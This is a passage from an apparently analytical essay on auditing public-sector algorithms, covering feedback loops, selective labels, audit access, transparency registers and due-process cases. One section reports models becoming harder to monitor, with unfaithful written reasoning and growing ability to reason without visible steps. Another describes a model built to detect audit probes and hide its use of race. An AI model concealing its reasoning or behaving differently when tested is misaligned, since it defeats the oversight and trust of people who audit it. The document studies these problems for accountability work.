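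If the agency kept a copy of every version, the auditor could rerun the one from March and confirm the 34 minutes. The program is small, so twelve copies a year would take up almost no space. But the finding would apply only to that version, and if the audit took six months, the agency would have refitted the program six times before anyone read the results.

The data are a harder problem, because the June estimate is based on records of how much care people received, and the program's own low estimates had limited that care. An auditor who compared the records with the care workers' timesheets would find every entry correct, but nobody could learn from the records how much care people like the woman would have used if the program had offered more.

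### Outcomes that nobody sees

Statisticians use the term "label" for the outcome that a model learns from, such as whether a released prisoner committed another crime. Labels are selective when the decision determines whether anyone can observe the outcome. The core problem, as D'Amour (2025) describes it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that the system is supposed to improve.

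Suppose Louisiana's parole board releases 100 prisoners with a low TIGER rating, and 10 of them reoffend. An auditor can check the low rating against that result. Another 100 have a moderate rating and have to stay in prison. The records would be the same whether 15 or 50 of them would have reoffended on parole.

Before the 2024 law, the board sometimes released people with moderate ratings, such as Alonzo Allen, which gave some evidence of how such people do on parole. The law has largely stopped new evidence of this kind. Prisoners are still released when their sentences end, but they are older by then, and their behaviour may be a poor guide to how they would have done on parole years earlier.

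Child welfare has the same gap. According to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only in cases that staff chose to investigate. A model that treats every uninvestigated family as safe will learn that staff were right not to investigate them, even if they were wrong.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains why it is risky for an auditor to fill the gap by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. The risk arises when the judge knew something that nobody wrote down. For example, a judge may release a defendant whose employer came to court and detain another with an identical record who came alone. If the released group does well, the employers may be part of the reason, and the assumption would make the detained group look safer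 than it is.

In that situation the data may support only a range of answers. To get a single figure, the auditor has to assume that nothing unrecorded influenced the decisions and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. Louisiana's parole law rules out the second assumption for anyone with a moderate rating.

A fixed model also has this blind spot, but the blind spot doesn't change. When a model is refitted on selective labels, the gap in one version's evidence affects the next version's rule.

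### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Even when everyone's outcome is visible, the decision may have helped cause it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

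Their framework needs only a few symbols. Let θ stand for the model's settings, such as its weights, and let Z be one case, meaning a person's details together with the outcome. D(θ) is the mix of cases that arises when the institution uses the model θ, and ℓ(Z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about case Z. The performative risk is then

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(Z; θ)].

It is the average error a model makes on the cases that result from its own use. The settings θ appear twice because changing them changes both the predictions and people's outcomes. In ordinary machine learning, the mix of cases stays the same whichever model the institution picks.

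A model θ_PS is performatively stable if

θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_PS)} [ℓ(Z; θ)].

No other settings would have given a smaller error on the data produced while θ_PS is in use, so refitting a stable model on that data returns the same model.

A hypothetical example shows why an auditor should worry about stability. Suppose a bank lends to a group of people at its lowest rate, and 10 percent default. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add half a point to the default rate. The bank predicts 10 percent, charges accordingly, and 15 percent default. It refits the model, predicts 15 percent, and 17.5 percent default. With further refits, both figures rise in ever smaller steps towards 20 percent, where the prediction matches the outcome.

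An auditor who compares predictions with outcomes at that point will find that they match exactly, even though half the defaults happened because the prediction led the bank to charge a higher interest rate. To discover this, the auditor would need to know what happens to similar people at a lower rate, which the bank no longer offers them.

The stable model isn't the most accurate choice. If the error is the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), the average error at the stable point is 0.16. Predicting no risk and charging everyone the lowest rate gives an error of 0.10, because fewer people then default. Refitting will never lead the bank to that prediction, since 20 percent is the best prediction for the data it now has. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn more generally in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from the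 lowest performative risk, which is a model's average error on the data that results from its own use.

Minimising performative risk would not necessarily be kinder to the people affected, though. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts tosses of a biased coin, and the prediction pushes the coin further in the predicted direction. In one version, the coin would land heads 70 percent of the time if left alone. The stable model predicts 75 percent, and the coin lands heads 75 percent of the time. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts 83 percent, and the coin lands heads 77 percent of the time. Its risk is lower despite the mismatch because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. An agency that pursued accuracy in this way would have an incentive to make people's lives more predictable, even by making them worse.

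Repeated refitting doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the error forms a bowl with curvature of at least γ, the slope of the error changes gradually (by at most a factor β), and the sensitivity ε of outcomes to the model is less than γ/β. In the loan example, γ/β is 1 and ε is one half, so each step is half as large as the last. With a sensitivity above 1, the steps would grow. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of these conditions fails.

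A public agency would rarely know its own ε. The theory also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same mix of cases, which is doubtful because people's past debts and prison terms continue to affect them. I treat the theorem as a description of what can go wrong rather than a test that an agency could pass.

### Inspectors who follow their own findings

Feedback can also preserve an old mistake without making anyone worse off. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) is about police patrols, but its reasoning also applies to a council that sends out a housing inspector.

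Say the council has two districts, North and South, and 10 percent of homes in each have dangerous wiring. The council's files contain 60 past violations from North and 40 from South, perhaps only because an earlier inspector lived in North. Every day, the software randomly chooses a district to inspect, with each district's probability proportional to its violations on file. If the inspector finds a violation, it goes into the file.

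Ensign and colleagues represent this process with an urn that holds 60 red balls and 40 black ones. Drawing a red ball sends the inspector to North. The ball goes back, and if the inspector finds a violation, another red ball goes in with it.

Over the next 1,000 inspections, the inspector can expect to visit North about 600 times and South about 400 times, and to find about 60 violations in North and 40 in South. The file then contains 120 violations for North and 80 for South. North still accounts for 60 percent of the total, and nothing in the process moves that share towards the correct 50 percent.

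Chance can move the share, but not in any useful direction. The long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting counts. If the counts start at 60 and 40, the share will probably end up between 50 and 69 percent. If they start at 6 and 4, the likely range is about 30 to 86 percent. The true rate of bad wiring affects only how quickly the file grows.

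A manager who saw the 120 and 80 violations would think the software had been right about North. If the council had also recorded the inspections that found nothing, an auditor could find the error by dividing violations by visits, which gives 10 percent in both districts. The model keeps only a count of incidents, and a real agency that did the same would have discarded the evidence of its mistake.

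Now suppose the rate is 10 percent in North and 11 percent in South. South should get about 52 percent of the inspections. Ensign and colleagues prove that South eventually gets practically all of them, whatever the starting counts, because a few more findings there lead to a few more visits, which lead to more findings.

But "eventually" can be a very long time. If the file starts with 50 violations from each district, a rough calculation that ignores luck suggests that inspectors would have to find about 7,000 more before South's share reached 60 percent, and over a trillion more before it reached 90 percent. For a council whose districts are nearly alike, the more realistic danger is that a bad starting point will have a lasting effect.

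The drift is faster when the districts differ more or when the software discards old records, which gives each new finding more weight. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use, and removed 1 percent of the records after each round. The first area should have received 57 percent of the police, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving all of them.

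Residents' complaints help because they can reveal problems in districts that no officer has visited. If complaints and officers' findings count equally, the paper's formula puts the first Oakland area at about 60 percent instead of 57, a small error. This assumes that residents everywhere report at the true rate, but tenants who fear eviction may not report bad wiring at all.

To correct the bias, Ensign and colleagues propose that the software leave out a larger share of the findings from districts that inspectors visit more often. In the equal-rate example, the council keeps a North violation with a probability of 40 percent, which is South's share of the visits, and a South violation with a probability of 60 percent. That leaves about 24 of North's 60 findings and 24 of South's 40, which removes the bias. Survey statisticians make a similar correction when they give more weight to people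 they were less likely to interview.

To apply the correction, the council has to record how likely each visit was when the software chose it. The correction fails for a district that never gets a visit, so the council must occasionally send an inspector to every district. It also assumes that an inspector is equally good at finding violations in both places. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if recorded crime doesn't track actual crime.

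### How many public systems retrain themselves?

Nobody seems to have counted the public-sector models that keep changing, and clear examples are scarce. The best documented is PredPol, a program that the Los Angeles police and other American forces used to decide where to patrol. According to Ensign and colleagues, the incidents police discovered each day were fed back into the system and affected its next predictions. In effect, PredPol was predicting where the police would record crime. When the researchers simulated the software, its forecasts varied widely from run to run. Filtering the data with their proposed method brought the forecasts close to the right split between areas, though they were still noisy.

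Amnesty International called the Dutch childcare benefit model self-learning, but most of the other systems in this history had fixed rules. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Arkansas formula caused harm without learning from data. Pennsylvania's points table stays the same until the sentencing commission changes it. Michigan's prison software is meant to rescore prisoners as new data arrive, which can be done without changing the scoring rule.

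The shortage of examples is plausible, since many of the jurisdictions that Liu and colleagues describe can't train even one model of their own.

Occasional refitting is probably more common. Australia's health department used more than 200,000 assessments to revise its home care algorithm. When an agency does this every year or two, auditors have time to examine each version, but the feedback remains if the new version is trained on the old one's decisions. A model that people refit by hand could therefore preserve a 60/40 mistake as fully as one that refits itself.

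### Language models that change between audits

A council that uses a language model to draft decisions usually rents it from a supplier, which may replace the model while the council's procedures stay the same. An audit of the old version then provides little evidence about how the new one behaves.

Successive versions of a model can differ a great deal. OpenAI tests how well its models can alter their written reasoning when told to, for example by leaving out certain words. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that for reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 Thinking did this in 1.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 percent. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that in March 2026, no model in a study of 13 had scored above about 15 percent. Anyone who concluded from that study that models could hardly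 control their written reasoning would have been out of date within months.

The same version can also give different answers to the same file. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so a model might recommend approving a borderline planning application in 70 percent of runs and refusing it in the other 30. If an auditor reran that file once, the result would match the original only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so a mismatch would not prove tampering. To show how much the applicant's result depended on chance, the auditor would need to run the file many times and report the proportions.

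Tools such as PlanAssist record a model's written reasons, but this may not solve the problem, because those reasons can leave out what actually changed the model's answer. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) had language models choose between imaginary immigration applicants. When asked about gender, the models answered that it should not influence such decisions, but their choices slightly favoured women, as people's choices did.

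*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searches for such hidden factors in decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. The method compares versions of the same file that differ in one respect and counts how often the decision changes in each direction. For example, if 70 loan applications went from approval to refusal and only 30 went the other way, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The method flags a factor when the shift is statistically significant and the model's reasoning usually doesn't mention it. It found several such factors in the hiring task.

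Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this offers a chance to catch a model that intends to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will slip through. They also warn that this chance may not last.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that models are already becoming harder to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some had weakened faster than AISI expected.

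One of the tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that earlier models solved problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40. The test didn't cover planning decisions such as loft conversions, and AISI is mainly concerned with software agents that might do something harmful. But if a model can do that much without written steps, an auditor can't assume that the steps in a planning file are the ones that led to the recommendation.

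AISI's earlier *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divided oversight into audits before use, monitoring during use and investigation after something goes wrong. If a public body relies on written reasons to investigate a resident's complaint, it may have a well-written explanation but no longer have access to the model that produced it.

### France's limit on algorithms that revise their own rules

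French constitutional law has addressed self-optimising models. In 2018 a group of senators challenged a law that allowed officials to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. They argued that if software can revise its own rules, the administration can't know which rules the software applied or publish them in advance, as it must with regulations.

In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), France's Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which reviews legislation, upheld the provision on decisions made solely by algorithm but set a limit. An agency must have enough control over its algorithm, and over changes to it, to give the person concerned a detailed and intelligible explanation of how the algorithm handled their case. The Council concluded that an agency therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

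The imaginary care program would break this rule if it refitted itself overnight and set the woman's care with no official involved. It would probably comply if officials examined and approved each monthly version first. In practice, the ruling would replace a continuously changing model with a series of fixed ones, which are much easier to audit.

The ruling leaves two large gaps. Its limit doesn't apply to a self-revising model that only advises an official, even if the official accepts nearly all of its recommendations. The ruling also doesn't specify how thoroughly an agency must check a new version before approving it. Approval alone doesn't prevent feedback either, because officials could carefully validate twelve versions a year that all learned from the same distorted records.

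### Human minds are opaque too

Defenders of algorithms can fairly reply that nobody can audit a human mind either. A judge may not know why one defendant seemed more trustworthy than another, and can always offer a respectable reason afterwards. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that this ambiguity makes discrimination by people extremely hard to prove. An algorithm may be mathematically opaque, but investigators can examine what it was built to predict and which data went into it, and can question the whole process in a way they can't question a person.

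An auditor can also rerun a stored model on the same case with one detail changed, which is impossible with an official. Nobody can go back to the old Dutch student grants office and test whether an official would have decided differently if the same student had arrived by bicycle instead of by car. With the Dutch childcare benefit model, an auditor could have changed only an applicant's nationality and compared the two risk scores. The studies of hiring and immigration decisions used much the same method and found influences that were missing from the models' own explanations.

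This seems to me a strong argument for software over unaided judgement, but only if the agency has kept what it needs to run the experiment. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves say that the benefits depend on having the right requirements in place.

An agency that uses a points table needs to keep the weights, the cut-offs and the person's answers as they stood on the day of the decision. If it uses a model that refits itself, it also has to keep every version, the dates each was in use and the data each was fitted to. If the model chooses whom to inspect, the agency should record how likely each inspection was to be chosen, including inspections that found nothing.

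For a language model, the agency also has to save the instructions and documents it gave the model, the settings and the full output, and it must know exactly which version it used. It can't store a copy of a model that it only rents, so the contract would have to require the supplier to keep old versions available for as long as people can challenge the decisions. An agency that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers can keep the file itself. Keeping these materials doesn't determine how much of them an outside auditor may see.

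Rerunning the model will show what changes its output but not whether the output was right, because the outcomes that selective labels hide are still missing. And if an official made the final decision, rerunning the stored model can explain only the draft. To find out why the official accepted it, the auditor has to ask the official, whose reasoning is as hard to inspect as it would be without the software.

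## What can an auditor find out, and with what access?

An auditor who can only read an agency's description of its software may learn little more than that the software exists. With access to the model, its training data and the records of its decisions, an auditor can often find out which groups the model treats differently and why. Even then, the auditor can't tell whether the decisions were right without knowing what should have happened in each case.

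| Access | What an auditor can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Published description | That the system exists, what it is for and who runs it | Whether the description is accurate |
| Test queries | How the result changes when one fact about a person changes | Rare failures that nobody thought to test |
| Decision records | How often the system selected people from each group | Why it selected them |
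| Source code | Whether a rule that people wrote matches the law | The rule that a learned model applies |
| Weights and training data | What a learned model does and what it learned from | What officials did with its output |

An auditor may have one of these kinds of access without the ones above it. Journalists in Sweden found signs of bias in a benefits model by examining records of whom it had selected, without seeing the model.

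### What registers leave out

Canada's federal government published its first register of AI systems in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. About 86 percent of the systems are for government employees. They include chatbots and translation software, but also programs that flag travellers at the border.

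Almost a quarter of the entries omit what data the system uses, and few describe how staff learn to use it. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, uses 28 banks of personal data to produce ranked matches and security flags. Its entry has little on what officers do with a flag, so a reader can't tell whether the software advises them or determines who can proceed.

The register also doesn't list Chinook, at least under that name, although immigration officers use it to process visa and permit applications. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the government left it out on purpose. Officials may not count it as AI. A register limited to AI might also have missed Robodebt, whose central error was a division by 26.

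Canada requires agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a count in which only 4 percent of 303 automated tools had published assessments, though some of those tools may not have needed one.

Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as reliable equipment rather than as a source of decisions that people might dispute. That is a fair criticism of the entries, but the study examined only the descriptions, not the systems. Even a thin list of 409 systems is useful to a journalist or lawyer who wouldn't otherwise know what to ask for.

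British departments describe their algorithms in a common format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The government made it compulsory for them in 2024, but parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that only 33 records existed in January 2025.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) record *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a machine learning classifier used to look for fraud in Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment, and the classifier assesses the risk of each request before the department pays. DWP began using algorithms for this in 2021, according to *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026). The record names the team responsible, so a lawyer knows where to send questions, but nobody can use it to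 check how the model treats people of different nationalities.

### What test queries can miss

An auditor with query access, or black-box access, can enter invented cases into a system and see its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this should be the minimum for any audit, because the results come from the actual system and the auditor doesn't need to understand how it works. Query access would be enough to test whether changing an applicant's nationality changes a risk score.

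Querying a system is a poor way to show that it has no faults. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. A model with only 30 yes-or-no inputs has about a billion possible cases, so an auditor who tests 10,000 of them covers about one in 100,000. The auditor has to guess where the problems are, and can easily miss a failure that occurs only with an unusual combination of facts.

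A developer who knows which tests are coming can prepare for them. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may adjust the system's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that developers can hide a model's use of race from two popular tools for explaining models. The tools alter a case many times and measure how the output changes, but the altered cases often contain combinations of facts that never occur in real files. The researchers built a model that predicted reoffending from race for real defendants, but from a harmless feature when it detected an altered case. The tools then often gave that feature as the reason for the model's decisions.

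There is no well-known case of a public agency doing this. But Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

Decision records offer some protection. The model in the experiment still judged real defendants by race, so comparing its real decisions would have exposed it. An auditor can also use records to check whether an agency has handed over a cleaned-up copy of its system. Suppose the copy and the real system disagree in 1 percent of cases. If the auditor reruns 300 randomly chosen past cases through the copy, the chance that all of them match is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. An auditor who finds no mismatch can be fairly confident that the two disagree in fewer than 1 percent of cases, as long as the agency hasn't altered the records and the software always gives the same answer to the same file.

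### What decision records show

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency pays a benefit to parents who stay at home with a sick child, and it used a machine-learning model to choose which parents to investigate. It refused to disclose how the model worked. In 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published findings based on figures they had obtained on people the agency investigated in 2017. The model had picked about 5,000 of these people, and the agency had picked about 1,000 at random.

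Because the agency had investigated everyone in the random group regardless of score, the journalists could estimate how common errors were in each part of the population without relying on the model's choices. They found that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree, including many who had done nothing wrong. They could not tell from the records which inputs caused this.

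In February 2024, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) analysed its own records of the advances model and found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the internal analysis under freedom of information law.

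The size of a difference between groups matters more than its statistical significance, because even a tiny difference can be significant in a large enough sample. The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. If two groups made half a million requests each, and the model flagged 10 percent of one and 10.12 percent of the other, the difference would be statistically significant.

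It also matters who decides what size of disparity is acceptable. In the *Universal Credit Advances Model* fairness assessment for 2024–25, DWP weighed the statistics against the amount of fraud and its own safeguards to judge whether the model was reasonable and proportionate. An outside auditor with the same records might have weighed them differently.

Small groups cause the opposite problem, because a large gap can go undetected. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 percent of one group and 15 percent of another. An auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is no gap. If the groups are the same size, the number of cases needed in each is

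n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80 percent chance of detection.

If the agency refits the model every quarter and each group has 500 cases a quarter, no version makes enough decisions for this test, and the chance of detecting a 5-point gap falls to about 67 percent. Combining two quarters would give enough cases but would mix two versions. If one version had the 5-point gap and the other had none, the combined gap would be 2.5 points, and the auditor would need about 2,500 cases per group to detect it.

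A larger comparison group makes a gap in error rates easier to detect. If the group with the higher error rate has 500 cases, about 1,400 cases in the other group are enough to detect the original gap. But if the gap is smaller, such as 10 percent against 12, the auditor would detect it less than a third of the time, even with millions of cases in the other group.

An auditor with a stored copy of every version can avoid this limit by running them all on the same large set of past cases with known outcomes. The results then don't depend on how many decisions each version made in its own quarter.

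### Spain's Supreme Court orders the release of source code

Spain's BOSCO program checks whether a household qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable people. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and the program reports whether the person meets the requirements. It gives a reason only when it can't complete the check, so rejected applicants don't learn which requirement they failed.

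Civio, a foundation that monitors Spanish public bodies, asked for the program's source code in 2018. The national transparency council told the ministry to release the technical specification and test results but let it withhold the code. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* recounts that, even without the code, the foundation found errors that kept eligible people from getting help. Civio told the courts that the program wrongly rejected widows and required large families to give a form of consent that the regulations did not mention.

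Two lower courts refused to release the code, relying partly on a government report that warned of attacks on the ministry's systems. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the feared consequences included access to tax data and the use of government computers to mine cryptocurrency.

The Supreme Court overturned those rulings on 11 September 2025. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) rejects both of the government's main objections. It reasons that copyright exists largely to reward creators and let them recover their costs, which matters much less when the state has written a program to carry out a law. It adds that the government could limit misuse by requiring Civio to keep the code confidential.

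An official report had argued that revealing source code makes any program's security weaknesses more serious. The court replied that if this general risk were enough to justify withholding code, nobody could obtain the code of a public program. It added that outside scrutiny can uncover weaknesses early, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. BOSCO's code contains no personal data about applicants.

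The court also held that the ministry's explanation of what the program does was not enough, because only the code would let an outsider check exactly whether the program's instructions match the legal requirements.

The judgment doesn't give everyone a right of access to every public algorithm. The court balanced the interests in this case and gave weight to the program's role in granting a social benefit and to the lack of an independent supervisor for such software. A lower court had also cited the state's interest in inspection and control, but the Tribunal Supremo dismissed this because nobody had explained how it applied. An agency that uses a model to detect fraud could still try that argument with better reasons.

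Civio won the case, but at the end of 2025, more than three months after the judgment, it was still waiting for the code.

*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) uses the judgment to argue that public algorithms should meet the same transparency standards as regulations, since both settle decisions in advance. The comparison suits BOSCO, whose programmers translated a regulation into code. It is harder to apply to a learned model. The source code may contain only the instructions for fitting the model and calculating a score, so an auditor needs the weights to see the rule.

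### What Rotterdam's model and data revealed

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to rank welfare recipients for investigation. The city stopped using it after its audit office warned of possible bias. Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* then obtained the model and its code, and published their tests in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The city had also accidentally released the training data, which covered 12,707 past investigations.

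The journalists could run the model on their own computers and change one fact about a person at a time. Being a woman raised the score, as did having children or speaking poor Dutch. Query access would have been enough to find this out.

The files also showed how the city had prepared the model's 315 inputs. Some came from caseworkers' notes on their impressions of a person. The software converted certain notes into a yes or no, depending on whether the caseworker had written anything, so praise and criticism had the same effect. An auditor who could only enter a yes or a no would probably not have discovered this.

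The training data also mixed deliberate fraud with honest mistakes, so a high score meant that a person resembled people who had broken a rule, whether deliberately or by mistake. Even with this much access, an auditor could not find out how investigators treated the people they visited, or how many rule-breakers the city had never investigated.

With larger models, access to the weights also makes the search for failures much more efficient. Casper and colleagues explain that an auditor can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and use this to look for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. The auditor can also examine the model's internal calculations, for example to check whether a language model treats conservative and liberal users differently. If nobody could work out a user's politics from those calculations, that would be stronger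 evidence of equal treatment than a collection of similar answers. Such methods are still imperfect, and researchers don't yet know how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

### Would openness help people cheat?

In 2026, DWP was testing a learned model that selects Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether an existing claim is correct. The department keeps some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Staff still decide what happens to people's payments. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect the review scheme to reach millions of claimants in the coming years.

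The department's reason has some merit. If a model flagged everyone who reported savings just under the legal limit, for example, a dishonest claimant who knew this could report a lower figure. Organised fraudsters would have the most to gain, because they could use the same knowledge on many claims.

Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny* reports Amnesty International's objection that these systems often rely on characteristics, such as disability, that nobody can change in order to cheat. The objection holds for some inputs, such as age, but claimants might lie about others, such as savings or living arrangements. The department could therefore publish the inputs that claimants can't alter or that it already verifies, and withhold the rest.

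France's family benefits agency gave the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net the source code of earlier versions of its risk score but withheld the current version. Withholding the current code makes cheating harder, but the public learns about a biased rule only after the agency has stopped using it.

DWP could publish much useful information without helping anyone cheat. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, reports that 21 percent of Targeted Case Reviews find a payment error. That figure doesn't show whether the new model is any good. If reviews found errors in 21 percent of the claims the model chose and 20 percent of claims chosen at random, the model would add almost nothing. If the random rate were 10 percent, the model would about double the yield. DWP could publish both rates, along with the rate of mistaken selections for each group, without revealing any selection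 criteria.

The risk of cheating does not justify withholding the model from an independent auditor who has to keep it confidential. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tests remotely without being able to copy the model, work in a secure room at the developer's offices, or write their tests on a mock version and have the developer run them on the real one. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities.

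Outsiders, however, can't easily judge how thorough confidential scrutiny was. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors at least disclose what access they had and which methods they used. The same details would help people judge less formal inquiries. The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into possible discrimination against certain nationalities in requests for Universal Credit advances. It reviewed research and stakeholders' reports, sought assurance from DWP and took no further action, according to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). An assurance based on tests of the model would be much stronger evidence than one based on the department's word.

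### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

An agency can use cryptography to prove that it applied the same secret rule to everybody. Kroll, Huey and colleagues describe how in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017).

Before it decides any cases, the agency publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It takes the file containing the rule, adds a long random number r, and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code:

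c = H(rule, r).

The code c is calculated from a random number and the file that contains the rule. Nobody can work out the rule from c, and the agency can't in practice find a different rule that produces the same code. If a court later asks for the rule, the agency hands over the file and the random number, and the court repeats the calculation to check that the result matches c, which it would not if the rule had been changed even slightly.

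The agency can also attach a zero-knowledge proof to each decision. The proof shows mathematically that the rule sealed in c, applied to this person's data, gives this result. The person can check it without learning anything else, including the rule itself. If an official secretly used a lower cut-off for a friend, the agency could not produce a valid proof for the friend's decision.

None of this shows that the rule is right. Arkansas could have sealed its home care formula with its coding errors and proved that it applied the same formula to everyone. The proof doesn't establish that the data are true or complete, so it would still have worked for the amputee whose assessor recorded no foot problems. An agency can prove that its rule doesn't use nationality as an input, but the rule might still use a postcode that closely tracks nationality.

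The proofs take little computing for a points table, but for a large language model they can take far more than the decision itself. The commitment alone takes almost none, and it is particularly useful for a model that changes. If the agency publishes a new code with every version, an auditor who arrives in June can confirm that the file labelled "March" is the one the agency sealed in March. The auditor must still either get the proofs or rerun a sample of March's decisions to confirm that the agency used that file.

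## Can the person affected challenge the decision?

While an auditor may spend months testing a model on thousands of cases, a woman who has just lost some of her home care has only her own case, a letter and a few weeks to respond. To challenge the decision, she needs to find out why she got this result, show what is wrong with it and reach somebody who can change it.

Most public bodies offer some kind of appeal, but it often can't correct the software's mistake. American courts have helped people more when software plainly determined the outcome than when a judge or official formally made the decision. How heavily the decision-maker relied on the software has begun to matter in European law.

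### Where a challenge can fail

In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court required states to give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before cutting off their benefits (The Contrarian, *The Algorithm Said No*). A full challenge has several steps, and automation can break any of them.

| Step | What the person needs | How automation can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To learn that there is a decision | The program sends a message to an account she no longer uses, or puts her in a slower queue without telling her |
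| Reasons | To learn which facts and rules produced the result | The letter contains a code or stock phrase, and staff can see only the score |
| Evidence | To show that a fact is wrong or missing | The form has no space for it, or the appeal uses only the original data |
| Review | To reach somebody who can change the result | The reviewer runs the same program again or has to accept its answer |
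| Remedy for others | To have the same error corrected for everybody | The agency corrects one file and leaves the program running |

Small losses at each step of a challenge add up. Suppose a coding error cuts the benefits of 1,000 people, and four in five of those who reach each of the first four steps get past it. Only about 410 people (1,000 × 0.8⁴) recover their money. The other 590 depend on the agency to look for everyone the error affected.

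### What courts have required

Eric Loomis challenged his sentence and lost, although the court attached conditions to the use of risk scores. Wisconsin prosecutors had linked him to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge cited this when ruling out probation and sentencing him to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS kept the weights secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how the program had calculated the score.

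In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that using the score did not violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind the score, and that he would have received the same sentence without it. But it required future reports to warn judges that the weights were secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that studies had questioned how it classified minority offenders.

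These warnings don't help a defendant much, because they caution the judge without indicating whether this particular score is too high. A defendant who checks the inputs can find a wrong birth date, but not a factor that the algorithm weights wrongly.

In K.W. v. Armstrong, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho after the state used a formula to cut their care budgets. The state first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. When the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained it, they learned that the records used to build it were so faulty that the state had thrown most of them out. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated due process, and ordered the state to fix it and test it regularly. Because this was a class action, the ruling also covered people who had never complained.

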